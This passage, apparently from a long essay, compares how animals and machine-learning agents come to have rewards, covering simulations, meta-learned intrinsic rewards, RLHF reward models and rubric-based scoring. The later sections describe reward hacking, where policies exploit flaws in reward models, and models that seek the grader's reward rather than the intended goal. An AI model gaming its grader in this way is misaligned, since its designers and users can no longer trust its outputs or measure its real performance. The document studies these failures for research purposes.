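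In a third experiment, the coins had real effects. As "vitamins", they added to an Ent's energy and made it more likely to reproduce, and as "poisons", they did the reverse. With vitamins, the coin coefficient rose to its maximum of 1 in about 4,000 seconds for strong vitamins and 8,000 for weak ones, and all 12 populations survived. With poisons and the slower rise in supply, the coefficient fell to 0.01, the Ents almost stopped picking up poison, and 9 of 12 populations survived. With the faster rise, none of the 12 survived. Bailey attributes the difference to speed, but the strength of the poison may also have differed, because he calls the fatal one "stronger" in one place and "weaker" in another. The 2024 preprint of Bailey's paper showed mainly single representative runs, in which populations with RULE survived the poison as well as the coins, so the repeated runs give a less favourable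 picture.

In the last experiment, the Ents had never seen a coin and started with a coin coefficient of only 0.001. When ordinary coins appeared, the coefficient stayed near zero for the whole 20,000 seconds, but when vitamins appeared instead, it began to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached 1 at about 15,000. A want can therefore grow from almost nothing, but only because the reward formula already included a term for coins. Bailey leaves open how a learner could add a term for something entirely new.

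### Could fixed rewards have done as well?

The Ents whose rewards stayed fixed could hardly learn to pass up a coin to avoid starving, because their learning algorithm gave little weight to distant rewards. They chose actions 50 times a second, and the algorithm counted each later step's reward at 99% of the one before. A penalty of 1 for dying in ten seconds' time therefore counted for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, compared with 0.3 for picking up a coin now. A more far-sighted learner with the same fixed rewards might have survived. But the Ents with RULE were just as short-sighted and most of their populations lived, so revised rewards can make up for poor foresight, as appetites do in Samuelson and Swinkels's model.

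A different fixed reward function might also have been enough. Bailey deliberately set the coin reward too high, and the last experiment suggests that a fixed reward near zero would have worked well for the Ents at every level of supply. No fixed reward for coins could suit both vitamins and poisons, but a reward for gaining energy could. Such a reward could also have stopped Kanagawa and Doya's agents from liking poison.

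The experiments lack the most important comparison, because the reward coefficients could not mutate in the runs with evolution but without RULE. We therefore don't know whether random mutation and selection of ordinary innate rewards would have let the Ents adapt in time.

It is also hard to say that any individual Ent learned what to want. All Ents share one policy, a neural network trained on everyone's experience, and the network does not take an Ent's own coefficients as input. Two Ents in the same situation will therefore act alike, on average, even if one gets ten times as much reward from a coin as the other. A coefficient affects behaviour only through its small contribution to the shared training. In the experiments, the population as a whole revises its wants, partly through the deaths of many of its members.

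### Copying what others want

RULE also depends on parents passing on rewards that their own experience has altered. Genes do not transmit such changes, and Baldwin designed his theory to work without this kind of inheritance. But people pass on tastes and ambitions they acquired during their lives, and some animals learn from each other what to eat. RULE therefore seems more plausible as a model of culture than of genetic inheritance, even though the program stores an Ent's coefficients alongside its genes for body size.

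Copying can spread good wants without anyone evaluating them. Suppose half of the young animals in a population want food A and half want food B. A is safer, so 80% of those that want A survive to adulthood, compared with 20% of those that want B. Among the adults, 80% then want A. If each newborn copies a randomly chosen adult, it has an 80% chance of wanting A, even though it inherited only a tendency to copy. If this generation survives at the same rates, 94% of its adults will want A.

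Suppose that B becomes the safer food. The next generation mostly copies the old preference, and only 20% of those that reach adulthood want B. That proportion rises to 50% in the following generation and 80% in the one after. Copying can keep up with a change that lasts for many generations, but it doesn't help if the better food switches every generation or two. Each correction also requires many deaths, unless the young can tell which adults are doing well and copy them.

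Animals do not always use such signs. In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Bennett Galef and colleagues found that rats come to prefer a food after smelling it on another rat's breath, even if the other rat is ill.

Culture is also a flawed test of wants, because a want that people copy can spread without helping them leave descendants, whereas a gene for a want usually spreads by helping its carriers do so. A monastery can last for centuries although its members have no children, because it recruits new members from outside. This cannot happen in RULE, where an Ent copies only its mother, so any want that stops Ents from reproducing disappears with them. If young Ents could copy any adult they met, a passion for coins might spread to new Ents faster than it killed those that already had it.

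### Motives without reward

In 2009 the philosopher Aaron Sloman questioned whether motivation has to involve reward at all. He argued that evolution cannot build in a motive for every situation an animal will meet, but it can build mechanisms that generate motives when those situations arise, and others that generate new mechanisms of this kind. In what Sloman called architecture-based motivation, an animal's motives come from the way its mind is organised, and it need not expect to gain anything by acting on them.

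A kitten that sees a string twitch might form the goal of catching it, much as a tap on the knee produces a kick. Something then selects one of the kitten's current goals, and the kitten tries to achieve it. The goal of catching the string disappears when the kitten succeeds or loses sight of the string. Kittens that chase string may grow into better hunters, which could be why the mechanism evolved, but the kitten doesn't need to know this or enjoy the chase, although it may well enjoy it.

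A second-level mechanism could create new reflexes of this sort. For example, a young animal might inherit a tendency to identify things that adults often do and it cannot yet do, and from then on to form the goal of doing them whenever it gets the chance. In the world where each generation feeds from a different kind of container, this animal would start opening the right kind because it had seen adults do so. It would keep trying even if the containers turned out to be empty, because its efforts never depended on predicting food. This could happen even if none of its ancestors had met that container and the animal had not learned a new reward.

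Sloman's proposal therefore conflicts with both main views, because under it animals acquire new wants, but these need not be rewards. It also avoids the regress, because nothing evaluates a new motive when it forms. Bad motives would still harm the animal, though, and only selection or competition from its other motives would limit them.

A defender of fixed rewards could reply, as with Sudoku and marathons, that a single innate reward for reaching one's goals would produce the same behaviour. But the two accounts make different predictions. If reward sustains the chase, a kitten that never catches the string should gradually lose interest, whereas a motivational reflex should keep firing, though the kitten might also stop because it was tired or had grown used to the string. Sloman's account still needs feedback. To get better at catching things, the kitten has to register when it has caught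 one. That signal would play much of the role that reward plays in Q-learning, but it would explain only how the kitten improves, not why it wants to catch string.

### Learning that stops using reward

Animals can evidently learn some things without reward. Rats learn their way around a maze that contains no food, and use that knowledge once food appears. Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Breaching the Bottleneck* that such learning could evolve in two stages. A species would first evolve to learn from reward, which is slow but works for almost any task. Selection would then favour mutations that let other information influence the learning, until reward was no longer necessary.

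In the simulation, an agent has ten steps to reach a target one unit away, and its reward at the end is 1 minus its remaining distance from the target. It can see where the target is, but its view is rotated by an angle that differs from one life to the next, so no inherited link between what it sees and where it should go can work. Each life consists of 50 attempts with the same rotation.

An agent could work out the rotation from a single step. If it moves east, the target should appear to shift west, so if the target appears to shift south, the view must be rotated by a quarter turn. An agent that learns from reward doesn't use this clue directly. It tries various movements and receives one number at the end of each attempt.

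The agents could evolve two kinds of learning, both absent at the start. One was standard reinforcement learning. In the other, activity in one part of the agent's neural network changed connections elsewhere, without access to the reward. In the run that Arnold and colleagues analysed most closely, learning from reward appeared in the third generation, and the second kind of learning began to assist it in the fifth. From about the tenth generation, the agents could learn something even with reward learning switched off. After about a hundred generations, reward contributed almost nothing to their learning, and by the end of the run's 1,500 generations they had stopped learning from it. Four other runs had similar results.

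An agent that relied on reward alone, without evolution, took more than 3,000 attempts to master the task. The evolved agent averaged over 0.9 within five attempts and reached its best performance in ten, more than 300 times as fast. It already scored 0.3 on its first attempt, because it was learning as it moved. Early generations set off in all directions, but later ones all began by moving the same way, apparently to see how the view changed, and then curved towards the target.

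Reward was still essential at the beginning. When Arnold and colleagues allowed only learning without reward, performance stayed near zero for all 1,500 generations. Apparently a useful way of learning without reward is too hard to find by chance, and learning from reward gives selection something to improve.

The final agents are a good counterexample to the first premise of the regress argument, because they learn well although nothing evaluates their behaviour as they learn. Evaluation took place across generations, when the program bred from the agents with the highest average reward. But these agents never learned a new want. Approaching the target was always right, and only the route to it changed. If approaching the target had become harmful in some lives, an agent that could not detect reward would have kept approaching it.

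The simulation also shares some of RULE's unrealistic heredity. About half of the mutations to the networks' connections were "guided", meaning they shifted a child's starting connections towards those its parent had learned, or fitted the new learning mechanism to what had happened in the parent's life. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this is biologically implausible and plan to try random mutations alone. Without guided mutations, evolution would presumably be slower and might not find the same solution.

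### How revision goes wrong

A reward that experience can change may drift. Suppose coins did not affect an Ent's chances, so that the coin coefficient was equally likely to rise or fall. After n births in one line, the coefficient would typically have moved by about 0.0114 × √n, which is 0.11 after a hundred births. In Bailey's experiments, some lines drifted towards a greater liking for coins and died out when this did not help them. A single animal that revises its own rewards is not protected by this kind of selection, because if its wants drift, there may be no other version of it with better wants to take over.

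A change to a reward can also cause further changes in the same direction. Bailey found that coefficients always went to their upper or lower limits if β was too large, probably because experience and expectation are both measured in reward. When the coin coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.3114, an Ent that picks up the same number of coins as its mother gets 3.8% more reward from them. Unless the expectation has risen by at least as much, the Ent will seem to have done better than expected, and the coefficient will rise again even though neither its behaviour nor the world has changed.

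Addiction is a related failure in real animals. If a want grows stronger whenever its object feels unexpectedly good, a drug that acts directly on the brain can strengthen the want without benefiting the body. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued that repeated use can make people want a drug increasingly without enjoying it more. On their account, the want no longer depends on the pleasure that first justified it, so it is functionally autonomous, though not in the way Allport meant when he described the workman's pride in a good job.

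Even a correct revision can leave a population vulnerable. The Ents that discovered vitamins were right to like them, but as they came to live on vitamins, their coefficient for food fell from about 0.3 to 0.13 or, with weak vitamins, to 0.04. Bailey did not test what would happen if the vitamins ran out. Raising the food coefficient from 0.04 back to 0.3 would take about 27 consecutive increases of 0.0095, one per birth, and a newborn Ent that doesn't eat survives for only about ten seconds.

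A cleverer learner could fail in another way, by choosing rewards that are easy to get. Suppose an animal can choose its own rewards and currently gets an average of 0.1 per step, from finding food on one step in ten. If it made every breath worth 1, its average would rise to at least 1 per step, and it could starve while believing it was doing better than ever. It would make this change only if it evaluated the change by the reward it would get afterwards. Judged by its existing rewards, breathing without finding food would be a very bad outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues formalised this point in 2016, concluding that self-modification is harmless if an agent evaluates possible futures by its current goals.

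With that safeguard, an animal would accept only changes to its wants that helped satisfy its present ones. It would seldom come to want anything new for its own sake, because it would value a new want only as a means to the old ones. It would also keep its old wants even if they no longer served its fitness.

Ents never face this choice, because they do not select their own revisions. When Bailey kept conditions constant and left most coefficients room to rise, they showed no general increase, perhaps because Ents that neglected food or mating for some other reward left fewer offspring. But survival depends only on whether a behaviour works in the world as it is, including that world's flaws. In an early version of the simulation, a sign error meant that moving produced energy instead of using it, and the Ents soon learned to live without eating by travelling backwards in tight circles as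 fast as they could.

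## How designers give learning machines their rewards

A programmer who finds Ents spinning in circles can correct the code, but nobody can do that for an animal. An engineer has to decide how much of a machine's reward function to specify before learning starts. The table compares four options, starting with the one that specifies the most in advance.

| Where the reward comes from | What stays fixed while the agent learns | Nearest thing to a genome | Nearest thing to a lifetime | Nearest thing to fitness |
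|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer writes it | The whole reward function | The reward code | One training run | The engineer's opinion of the result |
| An outer search finds it, then freezes it | The whole reward function, which may include a memory | The reward's parameters or program | One training run, from an untrained policy | A score that the engineer chose |
| A reward model learns it from human judgements | The reward model, until someone retrains it | The reward model's parameters | One round of policy training | Human approval |
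| It keeps changing during training | The procedure for changing it, and usually some outside check | That procedure | One training run, including every change | The outside check |

The analogy is weakest for fitness. In all four rows a person decides what counts as success, and may measure it badly, whereas nobody makes that decision in natural selection.

### A reward written by hand

The simplest option is a rule in ordinary computer code, such as the score in a video game or a check that a mathematical answer is correct. An engineer who dislikes what the agent learns can rewrite the rule and train another agent. This is a little like natural selection, except that the engineer has a purpose and usually compares only a few versions rather than a whole population.

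Even a simple rule can fail to reward much of what the engineer wants. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) tested Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the correct one. The solutions it accepted were right 96% of the time, but it accepted only 63% of the right solutions because it could not read answers in unusual formats.

Hamidi and Deacon describe a different limit, which applies to any reward that is a single number. Suppose foraging brings an animal 10 units of food a day with a 2% risk of injury, while staying at home brings neither, and the animal must keep its average risk to 1%. It should forage on half of its days. If its reward is the food minus a penalty for each injury, the animal does best to forage every day when the penalty is below 500 and to stay at home every day when it is above 500. At exactly 500, every mixture is equally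 good, so no penalty makes foraging half the time the single best policy.

### Learning a reward by gradient

Singh and colleagues found their best rewards by trying thousands of candidates. In 2010 Scott Niekum searched for reward functions with genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs, so nobody had to list the candidates first. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues used calculus instead, which makes it practical to search for a reward with very many adjustable parts.

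Their agents learn from an *intrinsic reward*, never directly from the *task reward*, which is the points that the engineer awards. A neural network computes the intrinsic reward at each step from the whole history of the agent's life, including where the agent has been, what it did and what task rewards it received. Each life starts with a random policy and consists of many attempts at the task, called *episodes*. Let θ be the parameters of the reward network and φ those of the policy.

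During a life, the agent adjusts its policy by the inner update:

φ ← φ + αG∇<sub>φ</sub> log π<sub>φ</sub>(a|s)

Here π<sub>φ</sub>(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and ∇<sub>φ</sub> log π<sub>φ</sub>(a|s) is the direction in which to change φ to make that action more likely. G is the discounted sum of the intrinsic rewards that follow the action in the same episode. Actions that lead to a lot of intrinsic reward therefore become more common.

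The outer search adjusts θ to increase the average *task* reward over a whole life:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The average runs over random starting policies and over the tasks an agent might face. The intrinsic reward affects this total only indirectly, by changing what the agent learns, so the search needs the chain rule:

∇<sub>θ</sub>J = E[G<sub>life</sub> × ∇<sub>φ</sub> log π<sub>φ</sub>(a|s) × ∇<sub>θ</sub>φ]

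G<sub>life</sub> is the task reward from the present step to the end of the life. The last factor is how much a slight change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the policy.

In a simple example, an agent can go left or right, and its policy has one parameter, φ, which starts at 0 and makes both equally likely. The intrinsic reward for going right, θ, also starts at 0, and α is 0.1. When the agent goes right, the gradient of log π is 0.5, so φ becomes 0.1 × θ × 0.5 = 0.05θ. That is still 0, but each unit of θ would have added 0.05 to φ. The agent then goes right again and earns a task reward of 1. The outer gradient is 1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the search raises θ, and future agents will learn to go right. If the task reward had been −1, the search would have lowered θ.

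An agent's lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to trace the effect of θ through all. Zheng and colleagues trace it through a limited number of updates and train a second network to estimate the remaining task reward.

### What the learned rewards did

They then froze the reward network and used it to train new agents. In one world, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place throughout a life but moved between lives. The learned reward encouraged new agents to visit places they had not yet been until they found the goal. A standard novelty bonus kept agents exploring even after they had found it.

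In another world, object A was worth between −1 and 1, C between 0 and 0.5, and B never more than 0, with the exact values fixed for each life. The learned reward led agents to try A in one early episode and C in another, then return to whichever was worth more. It always discouraged them from going to B.

The experiment most relevant to changing environments used the same three objects in lives of 1,000 episodes. Object A was worth 1 and C −1, or the reverse, and these values swapped every 250 episodes. After a swap, agents with the learned reward recovered quickly, while agents that learned from the task reward took longer. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for choosing the better object became negative. This made the agents' choices more random, so they were less committed to that object when the values swapped.

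Although θ was frozen, the intrinsic reward for going to A was positive at some times and negative at others, depending on what the network had stored about the agent's life. This is close to imprinting, where an inherited rule revises what is rewarding. The network was not only predicting task reward, because just before a swap it gave agents negative reward for choosing an object that still yielded a task reward of 1. The swaps came at the same points in every life, so the search could build their timing into the reward, much as it did for food that arrived halfway through life. It is less clear how well such a reward would work if the swaps came at irregular times.

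The learned reward also worked when left and right, and up and down, were reversed, when agents had four extra diagonal moves, and when they used Q-learning instead of the update above. Zheng and colleagues compared it with two methods that pass on a trained policy. Both did badly when the moves were reversed. With the original moves, the better of the two, RL², did better than the learned reward, because its agents already knew how to get around, while agents given the learned reward started each life from scratch. As with Robson's gambles and Damoulas's reversed actions, inheriting a want is better when the actions needed to satisfy it change, though inheriting the actions can be better if they stay the same.

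The comparison with a genome is inexact in several ways. The reward network receives as input the task reward that its success depends on, whereas an animal cannot observe its fitness. The outer search also calculates which way to change θ, and does so many times within one life. A genome gets no such directions and does not change during its carrier's life.

### Breeding reward programs

*Habitats*, the November 2026 method that pairs reward programs with policies, is closer to natural selection because it needs no gradient for the reward. Each program takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns a number. In every generation, the experimenters train a policy from scratch on each new program, then score every policy under every reward. A pair survives only if its policy scores higher under the pair's own reward than every other policy and a random one.

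Two language models replace mutation. A *Planner* uses the scores to choose up to three parents and describes what a new reward should encourage. A *Mutator* then writes the program for that reward. In a simulation of a running two-legged "cheetah", the Planner specified a fast backward gallop, and the resulting policy learned to run backwards smoothly. In a card game with no set aim, early rewards favoured putting cards in ascending order, and later ones combined order with spacing and prime numbers.

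The experimenters ran the method three times in each of four simulated environments. They measured variety by how much the policies' patterns of scores under the various rewards differed, with 0 meaning that all the patterns were the same. The final populations averaged 0.38, compared with 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 when each reward program was written without parents. The full method's policies were also slightly better at their own rewards in the final generation, but over all generations the version without the Planner did best on this measure. Each method scored its policies under its own set of rewards, so the variety figures are not strictly comparable.

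A fairer test used ten new card-game tasks. For each method, the experimenters froze 15 policies and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 episodes, the controller with the Habitats policies won about 62% of comparisons against policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The controllers with policies from the other two methods won 53% and 47%. Behaviour the agents had practised for no outside purpose was useful later, as opening empty boxes was for Singh and colleagues' animals.

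However, survival in this system does not depend on whether a reward is useful. A reward for collecting useless coins could last indefinitely if its policy collected coins better than any other, whereas in Bailey's world the same reward could kill off the Ents that had it. Because no agent's reward ever changes, *Habitats* also cannot show whether such changes would help.

### Answers that fool a reward model

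Programs are poor at recognising a helpful answer or a good story, so engineers often train a *reward model*, a network that supplies the reward for training another system. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, R, and adjusts its numbers to make the observed choices likely under the formula

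P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>R(second) − R(first)</sup>)

If the reward model gives the first answer a score of 2 and the second a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. A language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

A reward model suits the kinds of answers that people judged, as an innate reward suits the conditions that an animal's ancestors met. An innate reward can become unsuitable when the animal's surroundings change, but a reward model can fail even though people's standards may have stayed the same. This happens when the policy learns to write answers unlike any that people judged, and the reward model badly overrates some of them. Engineers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

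A reward model can do well on a test and still be dangerous to learn from, because a flaw that affects one answer in a thousand will affect most of them once the model being trained learns to exploit it. Hong and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model to check mathematical solutions against a reference answer, and it was right 89% of the time on a standard test. They then kept it fixed and used it to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. The language model's average score on five sets of problems fell from 38.5% to 24.8%. In a similar run with another model, the rewards rose nearly to their maximum of 1 just as that model's accuracy collapsed.

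To address this, they updated the reward model at every training step. Math-Verify, the strict hand-written checker, identified a correct solution, a language model altered it to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the correct version higher. With these updates, Llama scored 42.7%. The reward model's accuracy on the standard test barely changed during training, so the updates apparently helped by removing errors that the policy was learning to exploit, rather than by improving the reward model in general.

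Llama trained with Math-Verify, a good hand-written rule, as its only reward scored 42.2%. Changing the reward made a large difference compared with a frozen reward model, but only half a percentage point compared with Math-Verify. The changing reward also depended on Math-Verify to identify correct solutions.

### Retraining the reward, restarting the learner

Where no such rule exists, engineers can train a policy, collect people's judgements of its new answers, use them to retrain the reward model, and then train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process with small language models. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges so that they could compare the reward the policy was learning from with the reward it was supposed to satisfy.

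The gap between the two shrank with each round, but the improvements levelled off after about three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each reward model on all the judgements collected so far rather than only the latest. A plausible reason is that a reward model trained only on recent answers could stop giving low scores to the bad answers from earlier rounds.

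The policy's starting point mattered at least as much. Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they restarted each round from the original policy. When they kept training the same policy, it heavily exploited the reward model in the second round and never recovered, although the reward model kept improving. By then the policy varied its answers too little to discover better ones. Starting each round from a point between the trained policy and the original helped on average but did not fix the worst cases.

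This result casts some doubt on the idea that an animal should revise its rewards during life. A new generation can start again with a better reward, but an animal that corrects its reward halfway through life still has the habits it learned from the old one, and may have stopped trying the actions it would need to learn from the new one. Because the experiments used small models and simulated judgements, it is unclear how far the result applies to larger systems, and Wolf and colleagues found that larger reward models made it easier to continue from a partly trained policy.

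*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also alternates between updating the policy with the current reward model and updating the reward model so that it can still tell the new policy's good answers from its bad ones.

### When every answer gets full marks

A correct reward can also stop being useful. Many engineers now score open-ended work with a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria that a language model applies. The model being trained writes several answers to the same request and learns from how each answer's total differs from the group's average. If every answer gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every total, and the model learns nothing from it. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the opposite problem early in training, when criteria may be so strict that every answer scores badly.

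In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on a small language model that writes video scripts. The model wrote eight scripts for each request. When all eight got full marks on a criterion, another language model could replace that criterion with one based on differences between the scripts. It could replace up to three criteria at a time and left the rest unchanged. In one case, all eight scripts included everything the user had asked for, so it replaced that criterion with one for whether the plot made causal sense. A script that explained its ghost as a fear of failure, but left the supernatural events unexplained, now scored zero.

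The final scores used twelve measures that never changed. On a scale of 0 to 100, the untrained model scored 63.7, and the model trained on a fixed rubric for each request scored 72.0. Training with replacement criteria that targeted flaws gave a score of 75.8, compared with 74.0 for replacements that described desirable qualities. The same language model wrote the new criteria and gave the final marks, which might have favoured the method. However, human judges also preferred the method's scripts in 38 pairs and the other scripts in 13, with nine pairs undecided.

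Changing the criteria did not help by itself. Tian and colleagues adapted the method of *DR Tulu* (2025), which keeps the original criteria and adds a changing pool of others chosen to distinguish between the current answers. Their version scored 70.4, below the fixed rubric. Another method, which rewrites a shared rubric, also did worse than leaving that rubric unchanged. A likely reason is that these methods can discard or dilute criteria the policy could still learn from.

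The qualities of a good script stayed the same throughout training, but the reward needed to change because the learner had improved. An inherited timetable, like the one that might have helped Kanagawa and Doya's agents, could handle this only if all learners improved at about the same rate. Tian and colleagues' method instead changes the reward once an individual learner has met a particular criterion.

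### A reward that follows the user

In most of this work, the agent stops learning when training ends. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose agents that learn for months or years from the results of their own actions. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, go further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying that all learning is continual.

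Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, because a person who judges an action in advance may fail to recognise a good new idea. A teaching agent could learn from exam results, and a cooking agent from whether people liked the cake. Since no single measurement suits every purpose, they suggest that a neural network combine many of them according to what the user wants. If you asked for help with your fitness, the network might reward the agent for improvements in your heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If you later said you were exhausted, it could give steps less weight.

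The agent learns from frequent measurements, while occasional feedback from the user adjusts which measurements count. In Robson and Robalino's account of animals, the user's feedback would correspond to offspring and the measurements to meals. But the user can change which measurements count during the agent's life, whereas natural selection can correct animals' appetites only across generations.

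Silver and Sutton think this could make AI safer, because people could correct a bad reward gradually. An agent might stop being rewarded for making paperclips once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They accept that this is not guaranteed, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They present no experiments to test the proposal.

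They also acknowledge that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's single, permanent reward and everything below it as a means to that reward. On that reading, their proposal agrees with the main rival view about animals. The top-level reward never changes, and adjusting the lower rewards will not help if users' satisfaction is a poor guide to what is good for them, as when a fitness plan pleases a user after a week but has injured them after a year.

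### When changing the reward was worth it

The successful methods all used something outside the changing reward to correct it. Hong and colleagues used a strict checker, and Wolf and colleagues used new judgements from a model that never changed. *ARCO* (2026), a method for agents that carry out tasks in many steps, trains a second model to write criteria and score each step, but requires the scores to add up to the actual result of the task. It also penalises criteria that drift too far from their original language, because the scoring model could otherwise fit the results better by filling its rubric with meaningless text.

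The agents in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) come closer to rewarding themselves. At each step, the agent writes a comment on how it is doing, which guides its next action and also serves as a reward for training. Keeping this commentary up to date worked better than freezing it, which produced unstable or short-lived gains. But the designers delayed introducing the internal reward and later reduced its influence, so they evidently did not trust it to guide the agent indefinitely.

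It also matters when the reward is revised. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model both to answer requests and to write the rubrics for scoring the answers, switching between the two on a fixed schedule. After 200 steps, 32% of the groups of answers had identical scores, so the model learned nothing from them. After 1,000 steps, 44% did. The model's average on five tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 over the second 500 steps. Identical scores can mean that the rubric is too blunt or that the answers are all alike, and a new rubric helps only in the first case. Chen and colleagues' method therefore revises the rubric only when varied answers get the same score. It beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks tested.

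*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) applies the same principle to the software around a language model, such as its instructions and tools. After each round of tasks, the paper's method updates the list of weaknesses to look for, then changes the software to address them.

These methods all take more computation than a fixed reward. Hong and colleagues had to train two models at once and run a third to write wrong solutions. Tian and colleagues needed a stronger language model to write criteria, and had to do extra scoring after each revision. Wolf and colleagues' best method added to the reward model's training data and discarded a trained policy in every round. Where answers can be checked accurately with little computation, as in much of mathematics, the gain may be too small to justify the extra work.

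Engineers have therefore found it most useful to change the reward when the learner can exploit a fixed one or has learned all it can from it, and when something more trustworthy can guide the changes. Neither condition requires the outside world to change. The closest test of a changing world is Zheng and colleagues' experiment with swapped objects, in which the learner could adapt using a frozen reward network with a memory.

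## What becomes of a designer's aims when goals are learned

An engineer who wants a machine to give people honest help cannot put that aim into it directly. Training reinforces whatever tendencies earn high scores. The reward may measure the aim badly, and the machine may also learn to pursue something other than what the engineer rewarded. Animals have two similar gaps, one between fitness and innate reward, and another between innate reward and what an individual comes to care about.

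Researchers in AI safety have drawn opposite lessons from this comparison. Some hope to copy how people develop fairly stable values despite starting from crude innate rewards. Others point out that people generally do not want what evolution selected them for.

### What selection got

Selection favoured leaving more descendants throughout our ancestors' history, yet people do not want descendants above all. They use contraception, and few men volunteer as sperm donors, although it is an easy way to have many children. Selection left us with likings for things such as sex and sweetness that used to go with having descendants, and we kept those likings when conditions changed. On the pessimistic reading, a network trained to be helpful may likewise come to pursue things that merely went with helpfulness during training.

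Learned motivation seems to make this worse. A designer could in principle inspect a fixed reward function before an agent starts learning. If experience can rewrite the function, the result also depends on what happens to each individual. But revision can bring rewards closer to what matters, as it did when Bailey's Ents came to ignore coins. It widens the gap between the rewards and the designer's aims when nothing corrects the revisions against those aims. The standard for the Ents was survival, which no designer would choose as a machine's only purpose.

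Even a reward that stays fixed for life can fail when something new appears in the environment. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives a small example in machines. An outer search adjusted twelve numbers that set how much an agent's simulated needs mattered, how far they could be relieved and how fast they returned. Agents were rewarded for reducing those needs, as in the earlier nutrient example. The experimenters then gave new agents the selected reward and an action, absent during the search, that reset the needs without penalty. Their learning collapsed, and they did worse than agents trained only on the task. A hand-designed reward of the same form had failed similarly in earlier work, so searching for the reward had not removed the weakness.

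### Shard theory

Pope and Turner's shard theory is the best-known version of the hopeful reading. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines a *shard* as an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that certain situations activate. Suppose you tell a joke, your friend smiles, and the smile sets off an innate reward. Your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend. After this happens enough times, you have a "friendship shard", which inclines you to spend time with the friend when they are nearby.

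On this account, reward shapes what people want but isn't itself what they want. The friendship shard inclines someone to see a friend and need not involve any thought about reward. That would explain why someone who has never taken heroin can know that it would be intensely rewarding and still refuse it. They judge the idea by their current values, which concern their family or their work. An agent that judged changes to itself by its current goals would reject most such changes, and people's values might be stable for the same reason.

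A shard does not require reward revision, because ordinary learning can build the inclination without changing the rule that makes a smile rewarding.

If the theory is right, a designer might not need a reward that captures honesty perfectly. It could be enough to reward honest behaviour early and often, until the machine developed a tendency towards honesty that influenced what it later did and learned. Turner and Pope also think people provide a lot of evidence about how rewards turn into values, which designers could study instead of relying on an analogy with evolution.

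I think the weak point is the step from "people acquire stable values" to "designers could get the values they want".

The same process produces kindness, greed and lifelong feuds, but a designer needs one particular result reliably. Children also start with dozens of innate drives, if Byrnes is right, while a machine has only those its designers supply. Some people with psychopathic traits grow up in ordinary families and still show little concern for others, which suggests that good experiences are not enough without suitable innate rewards. Other people also reward and punish us throughout our lives, and values that seem stable under that pressure might be less stable in a machine that no longer depended on anyone's approval.

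### Is training a network like evolution?

In 2020 Byrnes found the Dead Sea salt experiment encouraging, because if genes could lead rats to seek salt in a state they had never been in before, programmers might be able to install a goal in a learning machine too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected that the rats' ancestors had been selected only for fitness, yet the rats had ended up with complicated machinery and no concept of fitness. He argued that wanting salt looks like a simple goal to us because we have much the same machinery.

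Byrnes replied that he and Yudkowsky were comparing the programmer to different things. He accepted Yudkowsky's point about a programmer who adjusts a whole network until it scores well, since that programmer is in evolution's position. But he expected programmers to write a brain-like learning algorithm and its reward code themselves. That would put them in the position of the genes that build the brainstem, which is more hopeful because those genes do steer what the rest of the brain learns.

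Today's language models fit neither comparison well. Training adjusts the whole network automatically, but engineers reward or penalise its behaviour throughout training, while its goals are still forming. Pope has argued that this makes evolution a poor guide. Selection acts on genes, and what a person learns is lost when they die. If our species is 300,000 years old and a generation takes 25 years, selection has acted over about 12,000 generations. One person's brain can adjust its connections every second for 70 years, or over two billion seconds, and selection cannot correct any of those adjustments as they happen.

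Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so by Turner's argument about learned concepts, genes could hardly have made them want it. By contrast, a language model has usually processed a lot of text about honesty and people's intentions before reinforcement learning begins, so rewarding honest answers might strengthen a concept it already has.

The best reply from the worried side, which does not depend on evolution, is that reward responds to what a network does, and different motives can produce the same action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an account in which training selects "cognitive patterns", computations inside a network that influence its actions and gain or lose influence. If two patterns lead to the same well-rewarded action, the reward alone does not favour the one the designer had in mind. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues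 (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right instead. A language model that has a concept of honesty before training probably also has a concept of being graded.

### When training becomes more varied

*Reward-seeking* means that a model chooses actions according to what it believes the grader (whatever process scores its answers) will reward. A model can score well without doing this, just as a kitten can become a good hunter without thinking about nutrition. Several researchers have tried to work out when training would favour reward-seeking.

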